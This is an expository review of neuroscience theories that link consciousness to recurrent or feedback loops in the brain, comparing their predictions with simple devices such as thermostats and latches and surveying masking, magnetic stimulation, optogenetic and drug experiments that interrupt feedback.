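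The comparison with dolphins works only if recurrence is the right ingredient. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that nothing except the recurrence itself indicates an experience in these cases, so it is unclear how anyone could test the claim. Lamme does predict, for example, that people will learn the colours they experience rather than the physical wavelengths, even when they cannot report what they learned. A positive result would show that the brain had computed colour, but a workspace theorist could say that it did so unconsciously.

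### Doubts about recurrence

*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states Lamme's hypothesis in its simplest form: a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. This counts too many systems as conscious, because the spinal cord contains loops and some neurons continue to interact recurrently even in deep unconsciousness. Lamme accepts that his theory is missing an ingredient. Block, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory*, suggests that recurrent loops are sufficient only under certain background conditions, which probably include intact connections with structures beneath the cortex. That would exclude the spinal cord, but someone still has to identify the conditions.

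Other critics look for counterexamples within vision. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) proposes a counterexample to necessity, that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone, and one to sufficiency, that recurrent processing occurs in visual cortex for objects people cannot see. *Open and closed loops* describes a computational model of attention that relies heavily on feedback to boost relevant signals and bind features. Its creators do not think the model explains consciousness, and they conclude that only some kinds of recurrent processing are essential for consciousness. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* rejects the theory altogether, arguing that the feedforward response in V1 reflects visual experience and that feedback from higher areas reflects thinking.

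Lamme used to think that feedback had to return all the way to V1 for a person to see anything, but he no longer does.

In 2006, Lamme also asked whether conscious experience depends on the recurrent exchange of signals or simply on the prolonged firing it produces. Recurrent processing keeps neurons in higher visual areas firing for longer, and the longer face-selective neurons fire, the more visible a masked face is. He proposed interrupting feedback to V1 with magnetic pulses while recording from face-selective neurons. If the neurons kept firing and the person still saw the face, the loop through V1 would not be necessary.

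### Edelman's reentry

In the late 1970s, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman made two-way signalling central to a theory of the brain. The cortex contains many maps, each a sheet of neurons that respond to some aspect of the world, such as orientation, colour or motion. The maps continually exchange signals along many parallel fibres running in both directions, a process Edelman called "reentry". Each map changes the activity of the others, and they settle on a consistent interpretation without a central area to combine their results.

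Edelman distinguished reentry from feedback as engineers use the term. A thermostat uses a single loop to correct departures from a target temperature, whereas reentry runs along many paths at once and has no preset target.

Edelman thought consciousness required reentry both to connect sensory maps and to link current perception with memories of what had been good or bad for the animal. This produced a unified scene that he called "the remembered present". He thought many animals had this primary consciousness. Higher-order consciousness, which included a concept of oneself with a past and a future, required further reentrant connections and, in its full form, language.

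Edelman and Giulio Tononi later proposed that the neurons supporting consciousness at any moment form a "dynamic core". Over hundreds of milliseconds, these neurons interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and together they can take on a very large number of states. The core's membership changes from moment to moment, so in their account no fixed set of brain areas is the seat of consciousness.

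### Ignition in the global workspace

Dehaene's global neuronal workspace is a network of neurons whose long fibres connect prefrontal, parietal and other areas. Specialised circuits elsewhere process information unconsciously and in parallel. If a signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, workspace neurons amplify it and broadcast it across the brain, making it available for speech, memory and planning. Dehaene calls the abrupt start of this process ignition.

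Ignition resembles a bistable circuit switching on, but the active state in the workspace is only temporarily stable. It must last at least 100–200 ms and can last longer if the person keeps the content in mind.

A brief flash can therefore produce a much longer experience, and a strong stimulus can go unnoticed if the workspace is busy with something else. Ignition can start without a stimulus, as when a person remembers something, and it also occurs spontaneously in simulations of the workspace. This makes self-sustaining activity more important in Dehaene's theory than in Lamme's, which does not specify how long recurrence must last.

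The workspace holds one conscious content at a time, though that content may have many features, such as the face, voice and words of someone speaking. Dehaene accepts that evidence that a person can be conscious of two incompatible contents at once would seriously challenge the theory.

### Loops in integrated information theory

Tononi later developed integrated information theory, which starts from properties that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and specific. According to the theory, whether a physical system has corresponding properties depends on how its parts affect one another. The theory measures the integration of these parts with a quantity called Φ (phi).

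In simplified form, a theorist calculates Φ by dividing the system into two parts and cutting the connections that run from one part to the other. The cut may change how far the system's present state constrains its own past and future states. Φ is the change produced by the least damaging cut:

Φ = minimum over all cuts of (difference between the intact system and the cut system)

If neuron A sends signals to neuron B but receives none back, cutting the connections from B to A changes nothing, because there are none, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any strictly feedforward network, however large, because it can be split into an earlier and a later part with no connections running backwards. This holds even if the network gives the same outputs as one with loops. If B does send signals back to A, a cut in either direction removes connections, and Φ can be above zero.

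Loops are therefore necessary for consciousness on this theory, but many systems with loops have little Φ. Melanie Boly, who presents the theory in Mudrik and colleagues, argues that the cerebellum is divided into small separate modules, each with minimal Φ, while the grid-like networks in the back of the cortex are well suited to high Φ.

Ongoing firing matters less in integrated information theory than in the other theories. A silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it was able to fire, because its silence also affects what its neighbours do next. People lose consciousness during a generalised seizure even though their neurons fire intensely and in synchrony. Boly says that finding a higher Φ during such a seizure would seriously challenge the theory. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a whole brain, so this test would have to use an approximation.

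### How the four theories compare

| | Recurrent processing | Reentry | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which loops count? | Feedback and lateral connections in sensory areas | Two-way connections between maps, and between perception and memory | Long-distance connections among frontal, parietal and sensory areas | Any that make the parts of a system affect one another |
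| How wide must they be? | Local loops are enough, but the theory sets no minimum size | Wide enough to link many maps | Across frontal and parietal cortex | No set width; the set of units with the highest Φ counts |
| How long must activity last? | No set minimum | Hundreds of milliseconds | At least 100–200 ms | No set duration of firing, but Φ should peak at the timescale of experience |
| Does it require self-reference? | No | Not for primary consciousness | No | No |
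| What would count against it? | Experience without recurrence, or recurrence without experience when attention and memory are intact | Experience that survives the loss of reentry | Two incompatible conscious contents at once | Higher Φ in a generalised seizure than in normal waking |

These differences lead the theorists to interpret the same results differently. For example, people often fail to notice an object because they are attending elsewhere. Lamme holds that they still experienced it, while Dehaene holds that they did not. Boly thinks they may have experienced some simple features without recognising the object.

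*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) applies three of the theories to recordings from crows. The crows indicated whether they had seen a faint stimulus, and the activity of neurons in a region comparable to the prefrontal cortex matched their answers, even when they were wrong. A workspace theorist could take this activity as a correlate of awareness. Lamme could reply that the crows may already have seen the stimulus through recurrence in their visual areas, and that the recordings do not show whether recurrence occurred. For an integrated information theorist, the activity might reflect only the task, since nobody has measured integration in a bird's brain.

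Researchers have also tended to test the theories on different aspects of consciousness. In a database of 503 experiments that Mudrik and colleagues cite, 97% of those bearing on recurrent processing theory concern the contents of consciousness, while 81% of those bearing on integrated information theory concern its level. An earlier analysis of this literature found that which theory an experiment would support could be predicted from its methods alone. Direct comparisons are more informative. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026) reports that one with 256 participants challenged important predictions of both workspace theory and integrated information theory.

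None of the four theories requires a strange loop. Lamme sets the "I" aside because it is present whether or not a person sees an object. Dehaene separates conscious access from a system's ability to represent itself, and Edelman reserves the concept of self for higher-order consciousness.

Integrated information theorists say that an experience exists "for itself", by which they mean that the system's parts affect one another. No part has to represent the whole. Critics have objected that a large grid of simple units could have a very high Φ. Such a grid would count as highly conscious even though nothing in it represented the grid.

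### Why higher-order theorists ask for more

Higher-order theorists argue that no amount of recurrence in visual areas is enough for experience. Stephen Fleming, who puts their case in Mudrik and colleagues, gives the example of a red apple. The brain can represent the apple well enough to guide a hand towards it without the person consciously seeing it. Feedback might make this representation more detailed and unified, but it would still represent only the apple. For the person to see the apple consciously, the brain must also monitor or represent its own visual state.

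In Fleming's model, monitoring can be quite simple. An additional layer estimates how reliable the visual representation is, and so whether it reflects something in the world or only noise. This can happen automatically, without the person thinking "I am seeing an apple". Other higher-order theorists require a much richer representation that determines the whole content of the experience.

Fleming also questions how researchers compare seen and unseen stimuli. People usually respond more accurately to stimuli they see, so extra recurrent activity may reflect better performance rather than conscious experience. Cameras and thermometers are also sensitive to their surroundings, but few people think they are conscious. A fairer experiment would compare trials on which people were equally accurate but differed in whether they felt they had seen the stimulus.

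Lamme replies that the visual system has finished combining an object's features before any higher-order state represents them, so the higher-order state does not explain why the experience is unified. Higher-order theory is also hard to test, because its proponents have not established which neurons do the monitoring. Fleming says he would have to reformulate the theory if people still reported seeing a stimulus after an experimenter switched those neurons off.

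Fleming allows that recurrence may be necessary, because visual and monitoring areas may need to exchange signals. His theory is closer to Hofstadter's than the other four because it requires the brain to represent one of its own states. But the monitoring layer does not have to represent itself, so the levels need not become tangled.

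## Engineering-style accounts and what they predict

A description of the loop's mechanism must specify more than that signals travel back and forth. An engineer building the loop would also need to know what it feeds back, how strongly (the gain) and how late (the delay), what keeps it stable, what ends its activity and what function it serves. With these details, researchers could predict what should fail when they remove a part.

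Two simple devices, a thermostat and a latch, show what complete answers look like. A latch stores one bit in a computer and can be made from just two inverters in a ring, which settle into one of two stable states.

| | Thermostat | Latch |
|---|---|---|
| What does it feed back? | The room's temperature | Its own output |
| Gain | Negative: a warmer room gets less heat | Positive, and above 1 between the two states |
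| Delay | Minutes, because radiators stay warm | A nanosecond or less |
| What keeps it stable? | A gap between the switch-on and switch-off temperatures | The voltage cannot go beyond the supply |
| What ends the activity? | The room reaches the upper temperature | A reset signal |
| Job | Keep the room warm | Remember one bit |

Nobody thinks either device is conscious, so if a latch would also satisfy a prediction, confirming that prediction in a brain cannot show that the circuit responsible is conscious.

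### Matching input with expectation

Adaptive resonance theory starts from a problem about learning, which is that a brain has to learn new things quickly without overwriting what it already knows. The theory's founder, the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg (2019), in *The resonant brain*, proposes that an input changes memory only when it roughly matches what the brain expects. The cycle runs as follows:

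1. An input activates a pattern of cells that detect features.
2. These cells send signals up, through connections whose strengths depend on past learning, to cells that stand for categories. The category cells inhibit one another until only those with the strongest input remain active.
3. The winning category sends an expectation back down, which represents the features that its members usually have.
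4. Features that are in both the input and the expectation stay active, and inhibition suppresses the rest.
5. If the match is good enough, the two levels excite each other. This resonance synchronises, amplifies and prolongs their activity, and the connections in both directions change to fit the matched features.
6. If the match is poor, a separate "orienting system" switches the winning category off, and the search moves on to another.

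*The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* explains how the circuit measures the match. The input excites the orienting system with a gain called vigilance, ρ, while the active feature cells inhibit it. If each feature counts as one unit, and the expectation confirms M of the N features in the input, a reset occurs when

ρN > M

For an input with 10 features and a vigilance of 0.7, the orienting system receives an excitation of 7. If the expectation matches 8 features, the inhibition of 8 outweighs this excitation, and the resonance can continue. If it matches only 5, the orienting system fires. Raising vigilance to 0.9 increases the excitation to 9, so even 8 matching features are too few, and the brain forms narrower categories.

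The loop also needs something to keep its activity from growing uncontrollably. *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory* explains that an expectation without input only primes the feature cells, making them respond more readily to later input. The downward signals therefore cannot normally start a resonance by themselves.

Grossberg also proposes that conscious resonance helps guide action. The image on the retina has a hole where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and blood vessels cast shadows across the image. Someone reaching for a point on a line could miss if they relied on this raw image and the point fell in the hole. Several stages of processing fill in the gaps. Grossberg predicts that the completed surface becomes conscious when the visual area V4 resonates with the posterior parietal cortex, which directs attention and movement, and that this resonance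 marks the surface as reliable enough to act on.

This account describes the loop more precisely than it explains experience. Grossberg holds that all conscious states are resonant but that some resonant states are unconscious, such as those that stabilise the brain's maps during navigation. He excludes these because they involve no cells that detect features of the outside world or of emotion. The mechanism of resonance does not explain why lacking such cells should make a state unconscious. A computer could also mark an image as ready to guide action with a single bit, so this function does not explain why experience should accompany it.

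### Ignition in a simulated workspace

Stanislas Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Jean-Pierre Changeux published a detailed simulation of ignition in 2003. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), Dehaene and Changeux extended it to study how activity already under way affects the response to a stimulus. The network has 960 neurons in four areas, from A at the bottom to D at the top. Each area contains two columns of 120 neurons, one for each possible stimulus.

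*The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008) describes a network in which signals going up from one area to the next take 3 ms and act through fast AMPA receptors. Signals going down act through slower NMDA receptors and take 8 ms between neighbouring areas and 14 ms from area D to area A. The strongest downward connections link columns that represent the same stimulus.

Each column also has its own loops. In one, signals travel from the thalamus through the cortical layers and back in about 25 ms, which favours oscillations at about 40 cycles per second. These local loops are too weak to sustain activity, so a column on its own stops responding soon after the stimulus ends.

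With long-range connections, a very brief stimulus still produces only a single wave of activity that passes up through the areas and fades. But if the stimulus exceeds a critical duration, the upper areas send enough excitation back to reactivate the lower ones, and all four areas keep firing for 200–300 ms. Neurons in area A then show two peaks of firing, one from the feedforward sweep and one from the feedback. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the downward connections, only the second peak disappeared. Weakening these connections raised the critical duration.

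The stimulus duration needed for ignition also depends on vigilance, modeled as a current that represents the effect of arousal systems deep in the brain. At high vigilance a 5 ms stimulus could cause ignition, while medium vigilance required 15 ms and low vigilance more than 30 ms. At still lower levels, even long, intense stimuli failed to cause ignition.

Near the threshold, identical stimuli can have very different effects. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15 ms stimulus to a simulated network 100 times. The second peak was either strong or nearly absent, with few cases in between, and the two kinds of trial diverged about 110 ms after the stimulus. Since this version of the simulation contained no randomness, the difference had to come from the network's state before the stimulus. Ignition was more likely when the signal arrived during a phase of the ongoing oscillation in which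 neurons were closer to firing.

The network can also ignite without a stimulus, starting in its higher areas. Dehaene and Changeux reran a simulation in which this happened, adding a stimulus at different times. A stimulus during the spontaneous ignition produced only a feedforward sweep, but a stimulus just beforehand ignited the network and prevented the spontaneous ignition. They suggest that this explains inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in thought miss something obvious.

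Ignition ends because neurons that have fired for a while become harder to excite. When the modellers removed this fatigue, the activity continued more or less indefinitely, so its duration depends on a setting they chose, and they treat 200–300 ms as only indicative. But the model does predict that brief stimuli above the threshold all produce activity of about the same length. In one set of runs, the activity lasted 230 ms, and only stimuli longer than that prolonged it.

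Changeux and Dehaene also describe simpler workspace models for tasks such as sorting cards by a changing rule. In these models, a wrong answer can end the current pattern of workspace activity. It produces a negative reward signal that briefly weakens the connections between active workspace neurons, so another pattern can take over. The mistake also raises vigilance, V, by half the distance to 1, while a correct answer lowers V by a tenth of its value. If V is 0.2, one mistake raises it to 0.6, but a correct answer lowers it only to 0.18.

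Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) later simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them, in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. Activity from a faint 50 ms input to V1 either faded or, after about 200 ms, switched a network of roughly 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, into a high-activity state. This network is bistable, so it stayed in that state until the trial ended or the modellers removed the vigilance signal.

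To get this result, the model needed a larger share of NMDA receptors in sensory areas than in higher ones, contrary to what much work on short-term memory had suggested. Klatzmann and colleagues then compared receptor densities in 109 regions of the macaque cortex and found the predicted decline, with a correlation of −0.81 between the NMDA share and a region's place in the hierarchy. This is good evidence that the model captures something about how the cortex is built, but weaker evidence about consciousness, because a brain could use the same network to hold information that it never experienced.

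The two models also differ in where activity lasts. In the 2005 simulation, the lowest area keeps firing along with the higher areas. In the 2025 model, V1 returns to its baseline soon after the input ends, whether or not ignition follows, and feedback from the ignited network tends to inhibit lower areas. Blocking late feedback to V1 should therefore disrupt ignition in the first model but have much less effect in the second.

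Nobody thinks that a program with 960 simulated neurons sees anything when it ignites. Dehaene and Changeux can reply that they simulated only a small part of the workspace and left out its broadcasts to the rest of the brain. On that view, the broadcasting matters at least as much as the loop.

### Loops that carry a model of the system

Robots with moving cameras can follow a person across a room. In *Consciousness as Self-Function*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis (1997) points out that nobody takes them to be conscious, and argues that they lack a rich enough model of themselves. In his account, this model serves to correct errors. A person who has mistaken a wolf for a dog must recognise "this is a dog" as their own belief, separate from the animal, before they can replace it. A thermostat with a faulty sensor cannot do this, so it keeps heating a warm room.

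Perlis does not say how much self-modelling consciousness requires. He notes that a praying mantis attacks other mantises but not itself, so it must have some model of itself, but he leaves open whether it is conscious.

#### Attention schema theory

In attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, similar to the simplified model of the arm in its body schema. Attention here means processing one stimulus deeply at the expense of others. The brain can't easily control its attention without keeping track of it, just as it can't easily control an arm without knowing where the arm is.

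A controller with such a model can predict the effect of a command before the result arrives. Suppose that attention takes 100 ms to shift. A controller that waited for the result might send the command again and overshoot, while one with a model would account for the shift already under way. For this purpose, the model needs to represent where attention is, how strong it is and where it is likely to go next, but not neurons or synapses.

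*The attention schema theory* describes how the brain's simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, leads to reports of experience. When a person attends to an apple, the brain represents that the apple is red, round and in a certain place, and also that the person is attending to it. Because the schema leaves out how attention works, it represents attention as a kind of inner grasp of the apple, without a physical mechanism. People sincerely report this as "awareness".

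Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, supports this with an argument about reports. A person can report an apple, or an experience, only if the brain contains information about it. If experience were something extra that neurons produced, it would have to affect neurons in turn, and in a precise way, before anyone could mention it. Nobody has found neurons that detect feelings.

Lamme could answer that experience is recurrent processing itself, not something extra, and that recurrent processing plainly affects other neurons. Graziano gives the example of blood flow in the brain, which has a complex pattern that people cannot introspect on because the brain does not turn it into information they can use. Recurrence would likewise need some representation in the brain before people could report it. This is a good argument that reports depend on a model, but it doesn't settle whether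 experience also depends on one, since an experience might occur without the information needed to report it.

Attention schema theory predicts that someone who lost the schema could still attend to things but would control attention less well and stop claiming to be aware of them. The theory does not specify a gain or delay for the loop. It also does not require the schema to represent itself, so it resembles Hofstadter's account mainly in holding that people have a misleading picture of their minds because they cannot perceive the underlying mechanisms.

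#### The beautiful loop

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, do require a model that includes itself. They work in active inference, a framework in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to reduce its uncertainty. They propose three conditions for consciousness:

- The system has a model of the world, which determines what it can know or act on.
- Possible interpretations compete to enter the model, and only those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run succeed.
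- The resulting beliefs circulate through the whole system, so that the model contains the knowledge that it exists. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "epistemic depth".

They distinguish this knowledge from self-consciousness, since a person can have it without thinking about themselves.

The most concrete part of the proposal concerns precision, which is the weight that the brain gives to a signal according to how reliable it seems. When an expectation μ with precision p meets a signal s with precision q, the standard way to combine them is

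estimate = (pμ + qs)/(p + q)

If a person expects a sound from 20 degrees to the right but the sensory signal indicates 30, precisions of 1 for the expectation and 4 for the signal give an estimate of 28 degrees. Swapping the precisions gives 22. Laukkonen and colleagues propose a "hyper-model" that sets these precisions for every layer of the system at once. The hyper-model extends the idea behind Fleming's monitoring layer, which estimates the reliability of visual signals.

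Engineers could build a single controller for all the weights, and it would help a system switch between, say, relying on sensory input and relying on imagination. But a camera that automatically adjusts its sensitivity to light also controls how much weight it gives to its input, so precision control alone is not enough for consciousness. In the theory, epistemic depth makes the difference, and it is the hardest part to turn into a mechanism. *Awareness of being*, a model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, suggests that depth could arise when a system attends to its own tendency to enter different mental modes, but describes the connection as speculative.

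#### Zarncke's predictions

In the online essay *Thou art rainbow*, Gunnar Zarncke argues that consciousness is what self-modelling looks like from the inside. A rainbow is real, but there is no arch in the sky, and Zarncke thinks people make a similar mistake about experience. The brain has to squeeze information about itself through a narrow channel, which hides how the information arose. Experience therefore seems basic and impossible to analyse. The essay derives eight predictions:

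- Only systems that model the world, and themselves as observers in it, should report or behave as if they had an "inner glow".
- Introspection should hide the processes behind it, and making them more visible should weaken the experience.
- Widening the narrow channel should reduce the sense that experience is indescribable without impairing performance.
- Damage to parietal or prefrontal hubs should distort a person's whole model of themselves, as when paralysed patients deny their paralysis.
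- Reportable experience should require a system to model its own modelling, and people who judge their own thinking more accurately should have richer experiences.
- Consciousness should depend on loops spread across the brain, even if disabling one hub can stop them all.
- Changing a person's perspective, for example with an illusion of swapping bodies, should move or dissolve the felt location of the self.
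- The feeling of being a self and the feeling that experience is simply given should be separable.

These predictions differ in value. The prediction about distributed loops is hard to refute, because it allows that disabling a single hub may or may not abolish consciousness. Any theory in which the brain represents the body would predict that body-swap illusions work. The last prediction is stronger, because it requires each feeling to survive without the other. Zarncke points to people on psychedelics who report losing their sense of self while experience still seems given, and to advanced meditators who report the reverse. These reports fit the prediction, but they come from different people in very different states.

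Readers of the essay raised further problems. One noted that language models could repeat human claims about consciousness without recursive structure, which weakens reports as a test. Another wrote that many long-term meditators become more convinced that consciousness is fundamental, whereas the second prediction suggests they should become less convinced. A third asked why someone who stares at a white wall without inner speech, and remembers it later, would need a self-model while staring. This reader also asked whether a program that reads its own code would count as conscious. In this account, Zarncke does not explain what separates such a program from a brain or specify a gain, delay or means of stopping.

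### Six predictions for experiments

Between them, these accounts make six predictions that researchers can look for in a brain:

1. There should be a sharp threshold. As a stimulus gets slightly stronger or longer, late activity should jump from little or none to its full size. The workspace simulations predict this most clearly. It would also explain results such as those in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, where people who could have rated the visibility of words on a continuous scale used it in an all-or-none fashion. **A latch and a thermostat also satisfy this prediction**, since both switch abruptly.

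2. Activity should outlast the stimulus. In the 2005 simulation it lasts for a roughly fixed time, while in the 2025 model it continues as long as vigilance does. Adaptive resonance also prolongs activity, but without a set duration. **A latch satisfies this**, and so does a thermostat when a brief draught sets the heater running for several minutes.

3. The response should depend on the system's recent state. In the workspace simulations this means vigilance, the phase of ongoing oscillations and whatever else has just ignited. In adaptive resonance theory, an expectation primes the cells that it matches. The beautiful loop theory implies that the current precision settings affect which interpretation wins. **Both devices satisfy this.** Between its two switching temperatures, a thermostat's heater is on or off depending on which temperature the room reached last.

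4. Something should actively end the loop. Adaptive resonance theory predicts a reset after a mismatch, and the simpler workspace models predict one after a negative reward. The 2005 simulation needs no separate signal, because fatigue in the neurons builds up until it stops them. **A latch with a reset input satisfies this**, and a warm room ends a thermostat's heating.

5. Cutting the return path after the first sweep should abolish the experience while leaving the early response intact. The 2005 simulation predicts this if ignition is what makes a stimulus conscious, and adaptive resonance theory predicts it because no match can form without the downward signals. The timing matters, because models of this kind need time to establish the loop. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, note that such models explain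 in this way why a mask hides a stimulus only if it follows within about 50 ms. **A latch satisfies the physical part of this prediction.** If someone cuts its return wire, the output still responds to the input but no longer holds the bit.

6. The system should have a model of itself that leaves out its own mechanism. Graziano and Zarncke both predict this, and Hofstadter's theory implies it too. **A simple thermostat or latch does not satisfy it**, because neither has a self-model. But a phone that displays its remaining charge as a percentage has a crude one, which leaves out the chemistry of the battery.

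A theorist can exclude devices like the latch and the phone by limiting which systems the predictions apply to. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022), for instance, holds that workspaces and integrated information produce consciousness only in systems that model the world and control a body within it. With this restriction, however, the loop is only part of the explanation.

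## Experiments that interrupt or alter feedback

Researchers have used masks, magnetic pulses, light and drugs to test whether blocking feedback abolishes an experience even when the feedforward sweep is intact. None of these methods affects feedback alone, so each experiment relies on an argument that the feedforward sweep survived. Most of the experiments also measure how well a person or animal performs a task, which is not always a good guide to what they experience.

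### Masks

In backward masking, an experimenter briefly shows a target and then a second image, called the mask. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, a mask that borders the target without covering it hides the target best when it appears about 100 ms later, and has no effect when the two appear at the same time. Feedback could explain the delay. By the time the mask's signals reach V1, the target's signals have moved up to higher areas. When feedback about the target returns, V1 is responding to the mask, which disrupts the exchange between V1 and the higher areas.

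Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) tested this idea with EEG in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*. Participants had to detect a square that differed from its background only in texture, and with a mask they did no better than chance. According to the review *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, areas beyond V1 responded strongly before 110 ms with or without a mask, but a response at the back of the head between 110 and 140 ms appeared only without one.

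A follow-up, *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing*, reports that feedforward activity at 121 ms did not vary with what people perceived, but recurrent activity further back in the brain at 160 ms did. Several later waves of activity, which alternated between frontoparietal and occipital areas, also varied with perception. These experiments therefore do not show whether people saw the target because of the local loop or the wider loops that followed.

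An older explanation of masking, which doesn't involve feedback, is that the mask triggers a fast response that overtakes the target's slower one and suppresses it. EEG sums the activity of many neurons, so it could miss a slight weakening of the feedforward sweep, and Fahrenfort and colleagues conclude only that masks work "at least partly" by disrupting feedback. In *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014) used eye movements to test whether masks weaken the feedforward sweep. People can move their eyes to a target so quickly that the movement probably starts before feedback does. If masks spare the feedforward sweep, they should not affect these movements, and the fastest ones did escape masking.

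Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masks to map where and when recurrent processing affects visual representations. They showed 24 photographs of everyday objects to 31 people during EEG and 27 people during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. A mask followed each photograph after either 17 ms, soon enough to disrupt recurrent processing, or 600 ms.

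Xie and colleagues then trained a classifier, a type of program, to identify from brain activity which object a person was looking at. From about 120 ms after the photograph appeared, a classifier trained on trials with one mask delay worked much less well on trials with the other, a sign that the early mask had changed the brain activity. Together, the EEG and fMRI results suggest that recurrent processing affects early visual cortex from about 100 ms, and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, at around 175 and 300 ms.

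Xie and colleagues assume that the early mask spares the feedforward sweep, so their results cannot confirm that it does. The results also provide little evidence about consciousness. During EEG, participants answered correctly 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, so they presumably saw many of the objects in both cases.

### Magnetic pulses

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the cortex beneath it. A pulse over the back of the head 80–100 ms after a stimulus can stop a person from seeing it. The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch argues in *A new low*, a defence of Lamme's theory, that such a pulse probably comes too late to affect the feedforward sweep. Critics reply that some of these pulses may arrive early enough to interfere with it.

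In *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) avoided interrupting the feedforward sweep from the eyes by starting the activity inside the brain. They applied a magnetic pulse over V5, an area that processes motion, which made people see a moving flash of light known as a phosphene. When a second pulse suppressed V1 about 25 ms later, people did not see the phosphene.

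This is some of the best evidence that feedback contributes to experience, because participants reported what they saw and had no stimulus to identify. It does not show that signals have to keep circulating, since a single signal from V5 to V1 might be enough. The pulse over V1 also disrupts V1's other activity, including signalling through its lateral connections and to other areas.

People with damage to V1 provide a further test. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* describes GY, a man who had lost almost all of his left V1 and was blind in most of the right half of his visual field. Stimulating the intact visual areas beyond V1 on the damaged side gave him no phosphenes, although stimulating the other side did. But Kozuch describes a later experiment in which GY saw a moving phosphene in his blind field when researchers stimulated V5 on both sides, starting with the damaged side. V1 therefore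 seems important for experience but not strictly necessary.

In another experiment that Kozuch describes, a magnetic pulse over early visual areas 100–140 ms after the mask allowed people to see a target that the mask would otherwise have hidden. He suggests that the pulse interrupted recurrent processing of the mask but not of the target. If so, information about the target was still present after the mask appeared.

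### Silencing V1 with light

Experimenters can use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to test whether an animal needs the late V1 response to figures that Lamme recorded in monkeys. If the chosen neurons inhibit their neighbours, shining light on the cortex silences it. Experimenters can delay the light so that it silences the late response but not the first.

Kirchberger and colleagues (2021) silenced V1 in this way in mice and found that the animals needed its late activity to distinguish a figure from its background. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* reanalyses recordings from mice doing this kind of task. The mice saw a patterned figure on the left or right and licked a spout on that side for water or milk. The part of the image that drove each recorded neuron was the same whether it belonged to the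 figure or the background, so any difference in response had to come through lateral or feedback connections.

The importance of late activity can vary with the task. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* reports experiments in which mice had to detect a change in a visual stimulus. Silencing V1 from the moment of the change reduced its excitatory neurons' activity to about 5% of the usual level. Silencing it 200 ms later left the first response intact and impaired performance only in sessions when the mice reacted slowly.

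A mouse that decides quickly may no longer need V1 after 200 ms. It may also have experienced the change before the light came on, so the result does not rule out a role for recurrence in experience. Both mouse experiments show what V1 must do for the animal to choose correctly. A mouse that chooses wrongly may not have seen the stimulus, or may have seen it and failed to use what it saw.

### Blocking receptors

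Drugs can also separate feedforward signals from feedback. In the brain, as in the workspace simulation, feedforward signals rely more on AMPA receptors and feedback more on the slower NMDA receptors, whose effects fade over about 100 ms. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors should therefore weaken feedback while sparing most of the first feedforward sweep.

Matthew Self and colleagues (2012) tested this by infusing receptor blockers directly into V1 in monkeys. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*. Blocking NMDA receptors reduced the late extra response to a figure. Blocking AMPA receptors weakened the first response but left the late difference between figure and background. Both NMDA blockers that Self and colleagues used weakened the response to the figure, but one lowered overall visual activity in V1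 and the other raised it.

Noorman and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people, using memantine, an NMDA blocker with few side effects. In a double-blind design, they gave each participant 20 mg of the drug on one day and a placebo on another. The first experiment had 29 participants and the second had 27 new ones.

The participants looked at a version of the Kanizsa illusion with three discs, which can seem to form a triangle. The image also contained line segments that could be aligned or misaligned, and turning the whole image upside down changed which parts of it were dark. The researchers trained a classifier to detect each of these features from EEG:

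| Feature | Connections it was meant to test | When decoding peaked (experiments 1 and 2) | Effect of memantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | Feedforward | 86 ms in both | None found |
| Alignment of line segments | Lateral | 242 and 297 ms | None in experiment 1, weak in experiment 2 |
| Illusory triangle | Feedback | 273 and 266 ms | Better decoding in both |

Noorman and colleagues predicted that memantine would make the illusion harder to decode, but the drug made it easier. Memantine did not change how well participants detected the illusion in either experiment.

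In the first experiment, participants looked for illusory triangles in two targets within a rapid stream of images. When the second target followed soon after the first, they often missed it because they were still attending to the first, an effect called the attentional blink. Memantine improved decoding of the second triangle only when there was no mask and no attentional blink. In the second experiment, memantine improved decoding only when the triangle was unmasked and relevant to the task.

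Direct tests did not find that attention significantly changed the drug's effect, so the results do not establish that the drug works only on attended stimuli. The masks in the first experiment had also removed any detectable trace of the illusion, which left little for the drug to improve.

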